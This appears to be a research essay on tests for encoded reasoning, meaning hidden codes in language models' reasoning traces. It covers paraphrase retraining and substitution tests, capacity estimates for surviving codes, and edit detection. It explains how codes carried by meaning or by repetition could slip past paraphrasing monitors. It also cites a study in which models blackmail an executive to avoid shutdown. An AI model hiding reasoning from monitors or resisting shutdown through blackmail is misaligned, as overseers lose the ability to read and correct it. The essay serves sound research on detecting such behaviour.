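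The copy trained on such text picked up the habit. On the same problem, it correctly finds that the cosine of 330° is √3/2 and the sine is −1/2, then writes "This is wrong. Let's try something different." It finds the same values again and rejects them again, this time claiming that the cosine has to be negative in the fourth quadrant, where it is in fact positive. We can't tell from one trace how often this happened. But if it was common, the copy trained on paraphrases had a disadvantage unrelated to any code, and its accuracy on MATH still stayed close to the other copy's.

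Roger's paraphraser kept the moments of doubt and made them blunter, so the copy trained on the paraphrased traces still learned to stop and reconsider. By contrast, the paraphraser in von Recum and colleagues' substitution test removed many expressions of doubt, and the models checked their work less.

### Rougher paraphrases and weaker models

In a second version, Roger cut each trace into several chunks and had the paraphraser reword them with a slightly different prompt, which made the style less consistent. One of these paraphrases, for a problem about the corners of a rectangle, contains the line "This doesn't help with X", where X looks like a placeholder from the instructions that the paraphraser didn't fill in.

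Copies trained on chunked paraphrases did somewhat worse than copies trained on the smoother ones. Roger didn't apply the length filter to the chunked set, and he notes that this makes the chunked paraphrases look slightly better than they would in a fair comparison.

The lower accuracy could mean that the model had relied on a hidden code, because chunked paraphrasing varies the wording more and so should destroy more of such a code. But the paraphrased text is also inconsistent, which makes it harder to imitate, and it contains plain errors such as "This doesn't help with X". One way to separate these explanations would be to apply the same chunked paraphrasing to traces known to contain no code and measure how much accuracy a copy loses when retrained on the result.

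Roger also repeated the experiment with four weaker base models, which Anthropic labels XL, L, M and S. All four did much worse than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, but each did about as well when trained on paraphrased traces as when trained on the originals.

The weaker copy's result adds something to the main result because a weaker model can generally do less in a single forward pass. If the paraphraser had removed an intermediate value from the text, the stronger copy might have recomputed it without writing it down, so the loss would not have shown up in its accuracy. A weaker copy would have failed more often. But a weaker copy may also be worse at learning a code from the original traces, in which case paraphrasing would have lowered its accuracy less. The similar scores are therefore reassuring but don't rule out a code that only a strong model can use.

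### Deleting words, removing the trace and counting to 3,000

Deleting words at random is a cruder way to damage a code. A code that depends on the exact order or position of words may fail when a single word is missing. Roger tested this only on the L model, deleting words from the traces before training on them. Accuracy fell slightly when 5% of the words were deleted and much further when 20% were.

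The drop alone is weak evidence of encoded reasoning, and Anthropic calls the evidence ambiguous. A copy trained on damaged text learns to write damaged text, and then has to solve problems using that incomplete reasoning. Losing a "not" or a quantity would harm any trace, even one that contained no code.

Deleting words from the paraphrased traces did about as much harm as deleting them from the originals, with no significant difference between the two. The paraphraser should already have removed much of any code, so the harm to the paraphrased traces probably came from damage to their ordinary reasoning. If the originals had also contained a fragile code, deleting words should have harmed them more.

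To measure how much the traces contributed to accuracy, Roger also fine-tuned a copy of the model on empty traces, so that it answered straight away. He reports that accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower without a trace than with one. He graded the empty-trace run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more leniently than the others, so the true gap is a little larger than the one he measured.

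This makes MATH a much better test than most of the question sets that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, where reasoning changed accuracy by a few points at most. When a trace raises accuracy by 50 points, even a code responsible for only a tenth of that gain would add about five points, and 1,500 evaluations would be enough to detect its loss.

In the last control, a copy learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Counting gives the model thousands of additional forward passes, and the later ones can draw on computations from the earlier ones. But the numbers are always the same, so the model can't use them to write down an intermediate result. If the accuracy came mainly from having more time to compute, and the content of the words mattered little, counting might have worked nearly as well as reasoning, but this copy also did badly.

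The result fits the view that the content of the trace matters. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could learn to do the computation internally while writing irrelevant text, because a short round of fine-tuning gave the copy little chance to learn to do so. A model trained for months with reinforcement learning might make better use of the same tokens.

### The repeats on later Claude models

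Anthropic has since used the procedure in system cards, the documents it publishes about how it tested new models. The main settings of four runs were as follows.

| Model that wrote the traces | Maths traces | Paraphraser | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early checkpoint | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH, 1,500 evaluations |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-final snapshot | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025, 16 samples per question |
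| Claude Opus 4.6, pre-final snapshot | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new prompt | AIME 2025, 16 samples per question |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, same as for Opus 4.6 | Internal maths benchmark, 16 samples per question |

Anthropic describes the two copies' performance as "very similar" in each of the three later runs. The traces all came from reinforcement learning on maths problems where the model had no tools, such as a code interpreter, so it had to do all its working in text.

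A model normally follows its reasoning with an explanation for the user. Anthropic also removed these explanations from the training examples, leaving only the final boxed answer after each trace. Otherwise, the copy trained on paraphrases would still have seen the original model's wording in the explanations. The copy trained on original Opus 4.5 traces did slightly worse than the snapshot that had written them, and Anthropic suggests the missing explanations as a possible reason.

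For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the original paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a new model and prompt. Anthropic reported that the original tended to repeat large chunks of the text it was supposed to reword, and that the replacement did this less often. The unchanged sentence about the fourth quadrant was therefore part of a wider pattern. The repetition also made the runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 easier to pass than the later two, because any code in the repeated passages would have reached both copies.

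Anthropic's conclusions became slightly more cautious even as the paraphraser improved. It judged that most of the information Opus 4.5 uses on maths tasks is "very likely" understandable to humans, but said only "likely" for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In all three cards, Anthropic limits the finding to the paraphraser it used, saying that information the rewording did not preserve made no meaningful contribution to performance. This accurately describes what the test measures, but it leaves open whether the model uses encoded information that the rewording did preserve.

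The choice of questions limits how small a difference these runs could have detected. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has two 15-question exams a year. If Anthropic used both exams from 2025, then 16 samples per question come to 480 attempts on only 30 different problems, and a true difference of one or two percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. If both copies get nearly every question right, a useful code also can't improve the score much. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic moved to an internal benchmark. It also kept the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, the same across all the evaluations in that run, so that no copy gained an advantage by reasoning longer.

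Each of the four runs used an earlier version of the model instead of the final one. Anthropic says this was more practical because the test takes a lot of resources, and it expects the results to carry over. For the three Opus and Mythos models, it argues that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually if it emerged at all. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it adds that the earlier version had already been through most of the reinforcement learning.

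The argument is plausible, but some evidence weighs against assuming that the change is gradual. In Schulz and colleagues' knapsack experiment, a large model needed only 30 training steps to adopt a code that its prompt described. Inventing a code unprompted would presumably take longer, but a skill that is slow to appear may still spread quickly once it starts to help, and these tests miss the final stretch of training.

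It also matters whether the models were penalized for visible reasoning steps, the kind of pressure that Roger and Greenblatt describe. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet traces came from runs with a fairly generous allowance for reasoning, so the model had little need to compress it. Anthropic reports that it did not reward or penalize Opus 4.5 for the content of its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Most people would expect a null result under those conditions, but it is still useful evidence against Ray's suggestion that training on successful traces could produce a code without any such pressure.

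With Opus 4.6, Anthropic again tried to keep the reasoning text from affecting rewards, but a technical error let it do so in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Anthropic says these episodes came disproportionately from the later parts of training and all involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. So few episodes probably had little effect, but the retraining test was poorly suited to detecting any effect because it used maths traces from a snapshot taken before training ended.

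## How much hidden information does a paraphrase remove?

Both tests need a paraphraser that removes any hidden code from a reasoning trace while preserving the stated reasoning. In some published runs, the paraphraser failed to do one or the other.

### One bit and three paraphrasers

Take the model that writes a bulleted list when a quantity is even and a numbered list when it is odd, and suppose that the quantity is even half of the time. The list then carries one bit, which is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If a paraphraser changes the list style with probability $p$, whichever style the original had, the information left in the list is

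$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain an event with probability $p$ is. It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is one half.

The table compares three paraphrasers. The second-to-last column shows how often the original model, which still treats bullets as even, recovers the parity from the list. The last column shows the same rate for a new reader that has learned the rule from reworded traces.

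| Paraphraser | Bits left | Original model is right | New reader is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swaps the two styles | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Always writes bullets | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Changes the style 20% of the time | 0.28 | 80% | 80% |

The swapping paraphraser changes every list but removes no information. In a substitution test, the original model would get the parity wrong every time, so its accuracy would drop sharply. In a retraining test, the new copy would learn the reversed rule and lose no accuracy. The paraphraser that always writes bullets removes the whole bit, because the style is the same for even and odd quantities. Choosing each list's style by coin toss would also remove the whole bit.

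The third paraphraser leaves about 0.28 bits, since $H(0.2)$ is about 0.72. It removes about 72% of the information, but a reader is still right 80% of the time. A reader who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so the original list raised accuracy by 50 percentage points, and the paraphraser removes only 20 of them.

The gap widens if the trace repeats the bit. Suppose the model writes five lists in the style that matches the parity, and the paraphraser decides separately for each one whether to change it. A reader who goes by the majority is wrong only if at least three lists have changed, and the probability of that is

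$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

The reader is now right about 94% of the time. The paraphraser still removes 72% of the information in each list, but it lowers the reader's accuracy by only 6 of the 50 points. So a small drop in accuracy after paraphrasing doesn't show that the code was unimportant, even if the paraphraser removed most of the information each time the code appeared. This repetition could arise without any planning for a paraphraser, because a model that keeps the same list style for the rest of a trace also repeats the bit.

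### Renaming, standardising and randomising

Real paraphrasers do some mixture of these things, in proportions that are hard to determine. In the comments under Anthropic's post on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet run, a reader asked Fabien Roger why paraphrasing a whole trace at once should break a code at all. If the original model always wrote an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turned all such lists into bullets, a copy trained on the result could learn to write an equation after bullets.

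Roger agreed that a consistent one-to-one renaming would leave the code in place. He was relying on the paraphraser either to standardise the text, so that several original wordings become the same one, or to randomise it, so that the new wording no longer depends on the old. In the reader's example, the link breaks if the paraphraser uses bullets for every list, including those never followed by an equation, or for a random half of them.

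This is why he sampled the paraphraser at temperature 1. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, so a phrase that appears in thousands of similar traces tends to get the same replacement each time, which is close to renaming. At temperature 1, the replacements vary, but random variation doesn't necessarily remove all the hidden information. The paraphraser that changes a list's style 20% of the time is also random, and it leaves 0.28 bits. To remove all the information, the chance of each new wording has to be the same whatever the original wording was.

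Chunking matters for a similar reason. A paraphraser that sees the whole trace can reword later lists the same way it reworded the first. If it rewords each chunk separately, it can't see its earlier choices and may reword the same phrase differently in different places. For this reason, the reader thought whole-trace paraphrasing was probably closer to renaming, though it might still merge several wordings into one.

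However, separate decisions make a repeated message easier to recover. The majority vote over five lists works because each list is changed independently, so the changed lists are rarely the majority. If the paraphraser decided once per trace whether to change the lists, all five would change together and the reader would be wrong 20% of the time, as with a single list. Chunking is therefore more effective against a code that needs consistent wording across the trace than against one that repeats the same message.

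Roger accepted that it was unclear where his paraphraser fell between pure renaming and complete randomisation. After looking at the paraphrases, he thought they were fairly standardised, with phrases such as "This is wrong" repeated. He said he would be very surprised if the paraphraser had broken less than about 20% of the links between wording and content, and he used this guess to bound how much accuracy could have come from encoded reasoning.

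### Three bits per kilobyte

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt tried to measure how much hidden information a paraphrase removes. They gave an encoder a question and a random message of $n$ bits to hide in its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. The questions were 256 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 algebra word problems from AQuA.

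Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest encoders and decoders they could, and let them run programs and call language models without limit. If a model hiding its own reasoning could do no better, the amount of information that survived paraphrasing would be an upper limit on how much the model could hide through paraphrasing.

To turn the results into bits, they counted the fraction $f$ of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly and treated every other message as completely scrambled. If $H$ is again the binary entropy, the capacity, meaning the average information that gets through per answer, is then

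$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

For a one-bit message that arrives correctly 80% of the time, this estimate gives the same 0.28 bits as the list. For a long message, it gives roughly $nf$, so a 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in ten counts as about 2.5 bits. The estimate is a little low because it counts a message with a single wrong bit as lost. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of estimating capacity, and their results didn't change much.

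Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity for hidden information to below 2 bits per answer. Answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters, and Roger and Greenblatt express the limit as 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This limit applies when the paraphraser sees the question and is told to keep only information relevant to answering it, and a second check penalises answers that look as though they might contain a message.

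Roger and Greenblatt concluded that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for a short answer, but reasoning models write much longer traces. At that rate, a trace of 20,000 characters could carry 60 hidden bits, enough to store the parity of 60 quantities. For long traces, they proposed paraphrasing at several points, much like the chunk-by-chunk method that later seemed to disrupt Claude.

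The 3-bit limit could be too high or too low. The programs could carry out many more steps in sequence than a model can in one forward pass, which would make it an overestimate. It could be an underestimate if a model with a long run of reinforcement learning found irregularities in language that human designers would never think of. The measurement also used a paraphraser only one generation behind the strongest encoder, and a wider gap might change the result.

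### What harmless text loses

The same experiments measured how paraphrasing affected answers with no hidden message. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. On the general instructions, paraphrasing lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers by 8%. On the algebra problems, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between the two models.

The small loss on algebra may understate the damage from paraphrasing, because the judge scored how good the working seemed and the researchers ignored whether the final answer was correct. A solution can read well after losing a number that a later step needs. The researchers did rule out the concern that a paraphraser that sees the question might just solve it again. When GPT-3.5 wrote new working with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, the result scored worse than its paraphrase of GPT-4's working, so the paraphrases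 kept something from the originals that GPT-3.5 couldn't supply.

In one published example, the paraphraser reworded every item in a numbered list of ten benefits of exercise but kept the numbering, even though its prompt told it to change the format. A bit of hidden information encoded in the choice between bullets and numbers would have survived the paraphrase.

In the other example, a solution about drawing cards multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphraser corrected the product to 1/208, though the answer is still wrong because the solution used the chance of drawing one particular card as the chance of drawing any king. In either test, repairs like this would raise accuracy after paraphrasing and could cancel out the accuracy lost by removing a code.

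Anwar and colleagues later tested whether Roger's paraphrasing prompt, adapted for text other than maths, would remove a code based on list style. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to summarise loan applications and hide one fact about the applicant in the summary's format, using a numbered list for one value and dashes for the other. The model then had to decide on the loan from the summary alone, and the hidden fact determined the right decision.

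Its decisions were always right with the original summaries, and right 96% of the time after paraphrasing with the adapted prompt. A harsher prompt, which told the paraphraser to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure, lowered this to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. If errors were equally common for both list styles, the formula for the single list gives about 0.76 bits of remaining information after the adapted prompt and 0.17 bits after the harsher one.

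These figures are for a model that still reads the lists by its original rule, and a reader who could relearn the rule might do better. With another code that Anwar and colleagues planted, the harsher prompt lowered accuracy to 38%, which is worse than guessing. A reader who reversed the rule would have been right 62% of the time, because the paraphraser had partly swapped the code, as in the first row of the table.

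The harsher prompt also damaged the content. A judge model compared original summaries with their paraphrases and rated the content as preserved in 97% of pairs from the adapted prompt and degraded in 16% of pairs from the harsher one. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, and in another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half".

To see whether such errors mattered, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Under the harsher prompt, accuracy on loans that should have been refused fell from 67% to 59%, apparently because the vaguer wording hid the high expenses that would have led to a refusal. Accuracy on the other loans rose slightly, so overall accuracy fell by only three points. A paraphraser like this could lower the accuracy of a model that had never used a code, and the overall figure would understate how much content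 the paraphraser had changed.

The 96% figure shows that a paraphraser with a sensible-looking prompt can leave one of the simplest possible codes almost intact. The figure doesn't carry over directly to the later system cards, because loan summaries differ from maths traces and Anthropic had switched to another paraphraser and prompt by its run on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could plant a similar code in maths traces and measure how much of it the newer prompt removes.

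### Codes carried by meaning

The codes discussed so far use features that a paraphraser could change without altering the reasoning, but a code can also be in the reasoning itself. Suppose a model is checking a general formula on a small case, and has learned to use 3 when some earlier quantity was even and 5 when it was odd. A paraphraser can change "let me try n = 3" to "consider the case where n equals 3" without affecting the code. To remove the code, it would have to choose its own number and redo the calculation, which would mean rewriting the solution.

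Every line of such a trace is true and readable, but the choice of test case also records the parity, which the reader misses. This makes it encoded reasoning in the sense used here. *Conceptual Steganography* demonstrates that codes carried by patterns of reasoning survive ordinary paraphrase better than codes carried by particular words. Anwar and colleagues found the same with two codes in the content of their loan summaries. The model could still read these codes at least 95% of the time after either prompt. They point out that a paraphraser that preserved meaning perfectly would have to preserve such a code. The tests assume that paraphrasing keeps the meaning and removes hidden information. Making the paraphraser more faithful therefore helps with the first part of that assumption but guarantees that the second fails for these codes.

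Roger and Greenblatt had already noted that when a model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example might carry information, and a weaker paraphraser may not be able to find another that works. An extreme case is a large prime number in cryptographic code, which a paraphraser might well suspect but could not easily replace. They suggest penalising unusual choices, for instance by preferring the standard textbook example, which leaves the model with fewer free choices for encoding information.

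In the discussion of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet run, Roger said he was more worried about "semantic encoded reasoning", which paraphrasing would not remove. He guessed that current models do as little of it as they do of encoded reasoning that depends on wording. The retraining results can't support that guess, because they only concern information that the paraphraser removed.

Schulz and colleagues' knapsack experiment gives some reason to doubt it. The packings that held the model's hidden values are the content of the trace, so a faithful paraphraser would keep them all. Most maths solutions involve fewer free choices than a knapsack problem, but they include some, such as which case to try first and which result to check.

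### Which model should do the paraphrasing?

Roger and Greenblatt recommend a paraphraser weaker than the model under test, so that it cannot read a hidden message and carry it over. For this reason, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword GPT-4's answers. But a weak paraphraser may not understand the text well enough to change it safely. In a computer program, for example, the order of two function calls might carry a hidden bit or might be essential, and a paraphraser that can't tell which must either keep the order or risk breaking the program.

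Weak models may also fail to paraphrase long texts. Anthropic's first run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly because Roger found it very hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase them at all. A stronger paraphraser is more likely to follow the reasoning and keep it intact, but also more likely to correct mistakes in it, as GPT-3.5 did with the cards.

Paraphrasing may also leave a code intact if the paraphraser is closely related to the tested model. One commenter on Roger's post worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paraphraser, might have learned a code and passed it on to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger replied that he would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise and keep a code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used, but he agreed that the choice was not ideal and wanted to see results with other paraphrasers.

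Research on subliminal learning makes the worry more concrete. It shows that a model can pick up a trait of another model, such as a fondness for cats, by training on text the other model wrote about something unrelated. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same model, but that it can also happen between models that don't if the training questions cover a broad range of topics.

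Paraphrases can pass on traits in this way too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested five traits. For each, a GPT-4.1 nano model with the trait wrote paraphrases, and another GPT-4.1 nano model trained on them. Two traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all, even though the researchers had filtered out mentions of the trait. They could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning as the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which acquired a preference for tigers from paraphrases by a paraphraser told to preserve the original meaning.

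In these experiments the paraphraser hid its own information in the wording. Preserving another model's code is a different task and probably a harder one, because the paraphraser would have to recognise the code or happen to share it. Models from the same developer could plausibly share a code. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, learned partly from reasoning text by earlier models, so a code could in principle reach both a tested model and its paraphraser from a common source. The tested model itself would be the worst choice of paraphraser, since it could write its own code back in. A model from another developer is less likely to share the code, but if the code lies in the meaning of the text, even an unrelated paraphraser will keep it.

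## What does a changed or unchanged answer show in the substitution test?

A model that doesn't encode its reasoning may still do worse after a paraphraser rewords its trace, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of encoding until the tester has estimated how much of the drop the swap would cause without it.

### Harmless reasons for a drop

A model continuing from text in an unfamiliar style may lose track of where it is in its reasoning or start behaving differently, as happened in von Recum and colleagues' test when the paraphraser removed the models' expressions of doubt.

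A paraphraser can also lose content, such as a "not" or a number. The risk grows when it rewords each chunk as soon as the model writes it. As an invented example, suppose a trace has 20 chunks and each rewording has a 2% chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer. The chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. The model would catch some of these errors but build later steps on others. If the tester rewords the entire trace so far at every pause, the paraphraser works on its own earlier paraphrases, and the opening chunk goes through it 20 times.

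Where the trace is cut also matters, because a cut in the middle of a calculation gives the paraphraser half an equation, which it may complete wrongly or turn into a sentence that sounds finished. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) always cut traces at the end of a sentence to keep them coherent.

The choice of questions alone can lower accuracy. Testers often keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with its original trace. If the model solves a question nine times in ten, that question will probably be kept, but the model will still fail it one time in ten on a rerun. Testers can therefore get a fair baseline by rerunning the model from the same cut with its own text unchanged.

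### The cost of splitting a trace into blocks

In Fabien Roger's exploratory experiment at Anthropic, just asking the model to put its thoughts into tagged blocks lowered its performance on MATH by 7%. Roger thought there might be less distracting ways to divide a trace.

The result suggests that any test of this kind should include a control in which the model uses the new format but continues from its own words. The figures in this table are invented.

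| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual format, model's own text | 85% |
| Tagged blocks, model's own text | 78% |
| Tagged blocks, paraphrased text | 76% |

The tags account for 7 of the 9 points by which accuracy falls. Without the middle row, a tester might blame the whole drop on the loss of a code. The remaining 2 points could easily be chance, because with 1,500 independent attempts in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the last two rows is about 1.5 points. The tester would need about 3,500 attempts per condition to bring the standard error down to one point.

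Even a reliable drop of 2 points would not by itself measure encoded reasoning, because it would include any harm from unfamiliar wording and lost content. It could also be an underestimate. If the model had been storing information in the trace's layout, for example in a list that ran across several paragraphs, splitting the trace into blocks might have broken the code before any paraphrasing. Subtracting the drop caused by the tags would then also subtract part of the effect. It is safer to find a format that barely lowers the model's performance, or to train the model to accept the interruptions, than to rely on subtracting a large drop.

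Testers can also run the whole procedure with the paraphraser replaced by a program that returns every chunk unchanged. Any drop must then come from the interruptions or from a software fault. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can recognise text that someone else has placed in their side of a conversation, reports a fault of this sort. The testing software had added tags, visible only in the raw requests, to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when it judged who had written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed its judgements.

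### Continuing from reasoning the model did not write

Unfamiliar text alone could cause part of a drop, and testing how well models cope with foreign reasoning in general helps to judge how much. Li and Goyal tested this on 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using maths questions that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts. Partway through a model's trace, they inserted the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different question, then let the model continue.

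On average, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time, but the rate varied widely, and models that were better at maths often recovered less often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the maths benchmarks, at 82.6%, but recovered from the interruption only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Inserting a passage about the wrong question disrupts a model's reasoning much more than paraphrasing does, so paraphrasing should usually lower accuracy far less. Differences between models still matter, because a 10-point drop would be more suspicious in a model that normally handles inserted text well than in one that doesn't.

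This tolerance also depends on training. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B. These models did about as well on the benchmark as models trained on traces from two other teachers, but they recovered worse. Reinforcement learning then improved their recovery by 15.3% to 28.9%. If a developer repeats the substitution test during training to see whether a code is emerging, the reinforcement learning that might produce a code may also make the model better at handling unfamiliar text, and the two effects could cancel out in the test results.

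Liu and colleagues have a related concern about their own scores, because altering a trace may push some model families further off-distribution than others, especially models trained intensively on one reasoning format. They therefore compare each planted-code model with the same model before it learned the code. A developer could make a similar comparison with an earlier checkpoint, but would have to assume that the checkpoint had no code of its own.

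In Li and Goyal's experiment, the inserted passage did the most harm at the start of a trace, where models usually restate the question. When they left the model's original first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. This might help explain why the R1-Distill models in von Recum and colleagues' test lost the most accuracy when the paraphraser reworded only the first tenth of the trace. A tester can check this explanation by leaving the opening paragraph unchanged. Doing so barely weakens the test, because the model has computed hardly anything by then that it could encode.

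Foreign text can also have too little effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers tried to discourage this by inserting sentences such as "But is that ethical?" into the models' reasoning. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. Most of the insertions barely changed how often the models chose blackmail.

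Macar and colleagues then tried resampling. They had the model write many alternative continuations from the same point and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These sentences had much larger effects than the foreign ones and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The foreign sentences often seemed out of place, and the models tended to ignore them or quickly move on.

The difference was less clear in maths. On MATH problems, 9.2% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning may be more receptive to outside corrections. We therefore can't use the blackmail result to predict how strongly a model would respond to a paraphrase in a maths trace.

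Having the model reword the trace by resampling would keep the text familiar to it, but the model could write its own code back in. An outside paraphraser is useful because it doesn't follow the model's habits, though this also makes the text unfamiliar to the model.

### Whether the model notices the edit

A model that recognises an edit might react to the edit itself, perhaps by starting again or concluding that it is being tested. The open models that Napa and colleagues studied seem unlikely to do this often. Besides paraphrasing, the researchers deleted the second half of some traces and replaced others with traces from a different model. Even when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models mostly did not detect these changes significantly better than chance on two of the three question sets. In early trials without a warning, which is how a substitution test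 normally runs, they performed at chance.

The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than changes to another model's. They were much better at spotting a step unrelated to the problem. When told that someone had inserted one, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that they respond to odd content and have little sense of their own style.

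*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) criticises yes-or-no questions about tampering because models tend to answer yes. In Napa and colleagues' main experiments, half of the traces had been changed, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 50%. The bias could have hidden some ability to detect edits but could not have produced a high score.

Stronger models may be more likely to notice inserted reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between simple options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted reasoning that argued for the other option and stopped mid-sentence. For closed models that did not accept inserted reasoning, they put an open thinking block in the visible reply.

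Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time. When asked afterwards whether someone else had written part of its output, it correctly said so in about 35% of cases, and it never said this about text it had written itself. With more revealing questions, it identified up to 95% of the inserted reasoning. In 25% of trials, it rejected the inserted position but did not identify the text as someone else's, so asking a model whether it noticed an edit doesn't reliably show whether the edit affected it.

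Wang and colleagues also found that a style mismatch mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while a preference mismatch mainly affected whether it returned to its own answer. A faithful paraphrase changes the style but keeps the argument, so if the finding carries over to reasoning about problems with a right answer, strong models might recognise a paraphrase fairly often without changing their answers because of it.

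### Reasons for an unchanged answer

When paraphrasing leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have copied it from the reworded text. Li and Goyal found this problem when they gave ten models the opening parts of correct traces from stronger models, using questions that these models had solved at most once in eight attempts. The models then solved 26.7% of the questions on average, but 18.6% of the supplied passages already contained the correct answer. For the smallest R1-Distill model, the figures were 28.4% and 25.6%. Copying could account for much of the apparent benefit, although the models sometimes rejected a correct answer that was already in the text.

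The remedy is to cut the trace before it reveals the answer. Removing the last line is often not enough, because reasoning models may find the answer early and spend the rest of the trace checking it. The trace about the cosecant of 330° reached −2 within a few lines, so the cut would have to come before then. A passage can also reveal the answer without stating it, for example by ending with "so we need to double 7".

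A tester can check the cut by giving the shortened trace to another model and asking it to guess the answer without working anything out. If it usually guesses correctly, the cut is too late. Wang and colleagues used a similar check for the opposite purpose. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 predict a choice from each inserted passage and dropped those whose direction it could not predict.

The answer may also stay the same because the model never needed the trace. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) separates whether a trace contains suspicious text from whether the answer depends on it, and finds that this dependence varies with the task. A long, sensible trace is not evidence that the answer depends on it, because models often write out their reasoning when they don't have to, according to *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*.

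The test therefore needs questions that the model fails without reasoning, like the puzzles Liu and colleagues chose. But *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that the need for written reasoning depends on both the model and the task, not just on difficulty. A tester should therefore measure that need on the model under test. Liu and colleagues chose their puzzles using one model and planted their codes in another, so their necessity score was a useful extra check.

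A model can need written reasoning without needing the part that the tester reworded. If the paraphraser changes only the first tenth of a trace, the model may ignore the paraphrased text and solve the problem again, writing new encoded reasoning. Macar and colleagues found that models often bring back an idea after someone removes it from their reasoning, so they resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere later in the trace, then measured the effect of its absence.

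In a substitution test, if a model receives half of a reasoning trace but then writes as much as it normally would for the whole problem, it has probably started again. Asking for an answer straight after the supplied text prevents this, but it can't rule out the remaining possibility that the code survived the paraphrase.

### Supplying the trace a little at a time

The tester can tell these explanations apart more easily by supplying different shares of the trace and measuring accuracy at each point. Suppose a model uses a code in the middle of its reasoning, and it has to answer immediately after reading either part of its original trace or a paraphrase of that part.

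| Share of the trace supplied | Accuracy with original text | Accuracy with paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 32% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 41% |
| 75% | 74% | 52% |
| 100% | 90% | 89% |

Accuracy with the two versions differs by 14 points halfway through the trace and by 22 points at three quarters, but by only one point when the trace is complete and states the answer. A test that used only complete traces would miss the larger gaps. If the model didn't need its trace, accuracy would be high from the first row onwards. If it needed the trace but used no code, accuracy should rise together in both columns.

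A gap in the middle still needs the same controls as any other drop, since unfamiliar wording could also cause one. Testing only immediate answers may also miss a stored value that becomes useful only after many more steps, because the model has no chance to write those steps down. To address this, the tester can also measure accuracy when the model finishes its reasoning before answering, and then check that it has not restarted the problem.

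Macar and colleagues used a similar method to trace the influence of a hint. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They picked 40 traces, each from a different question, that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the same model longer and longer portions of each trace, and sampled 100 continuations from each point.

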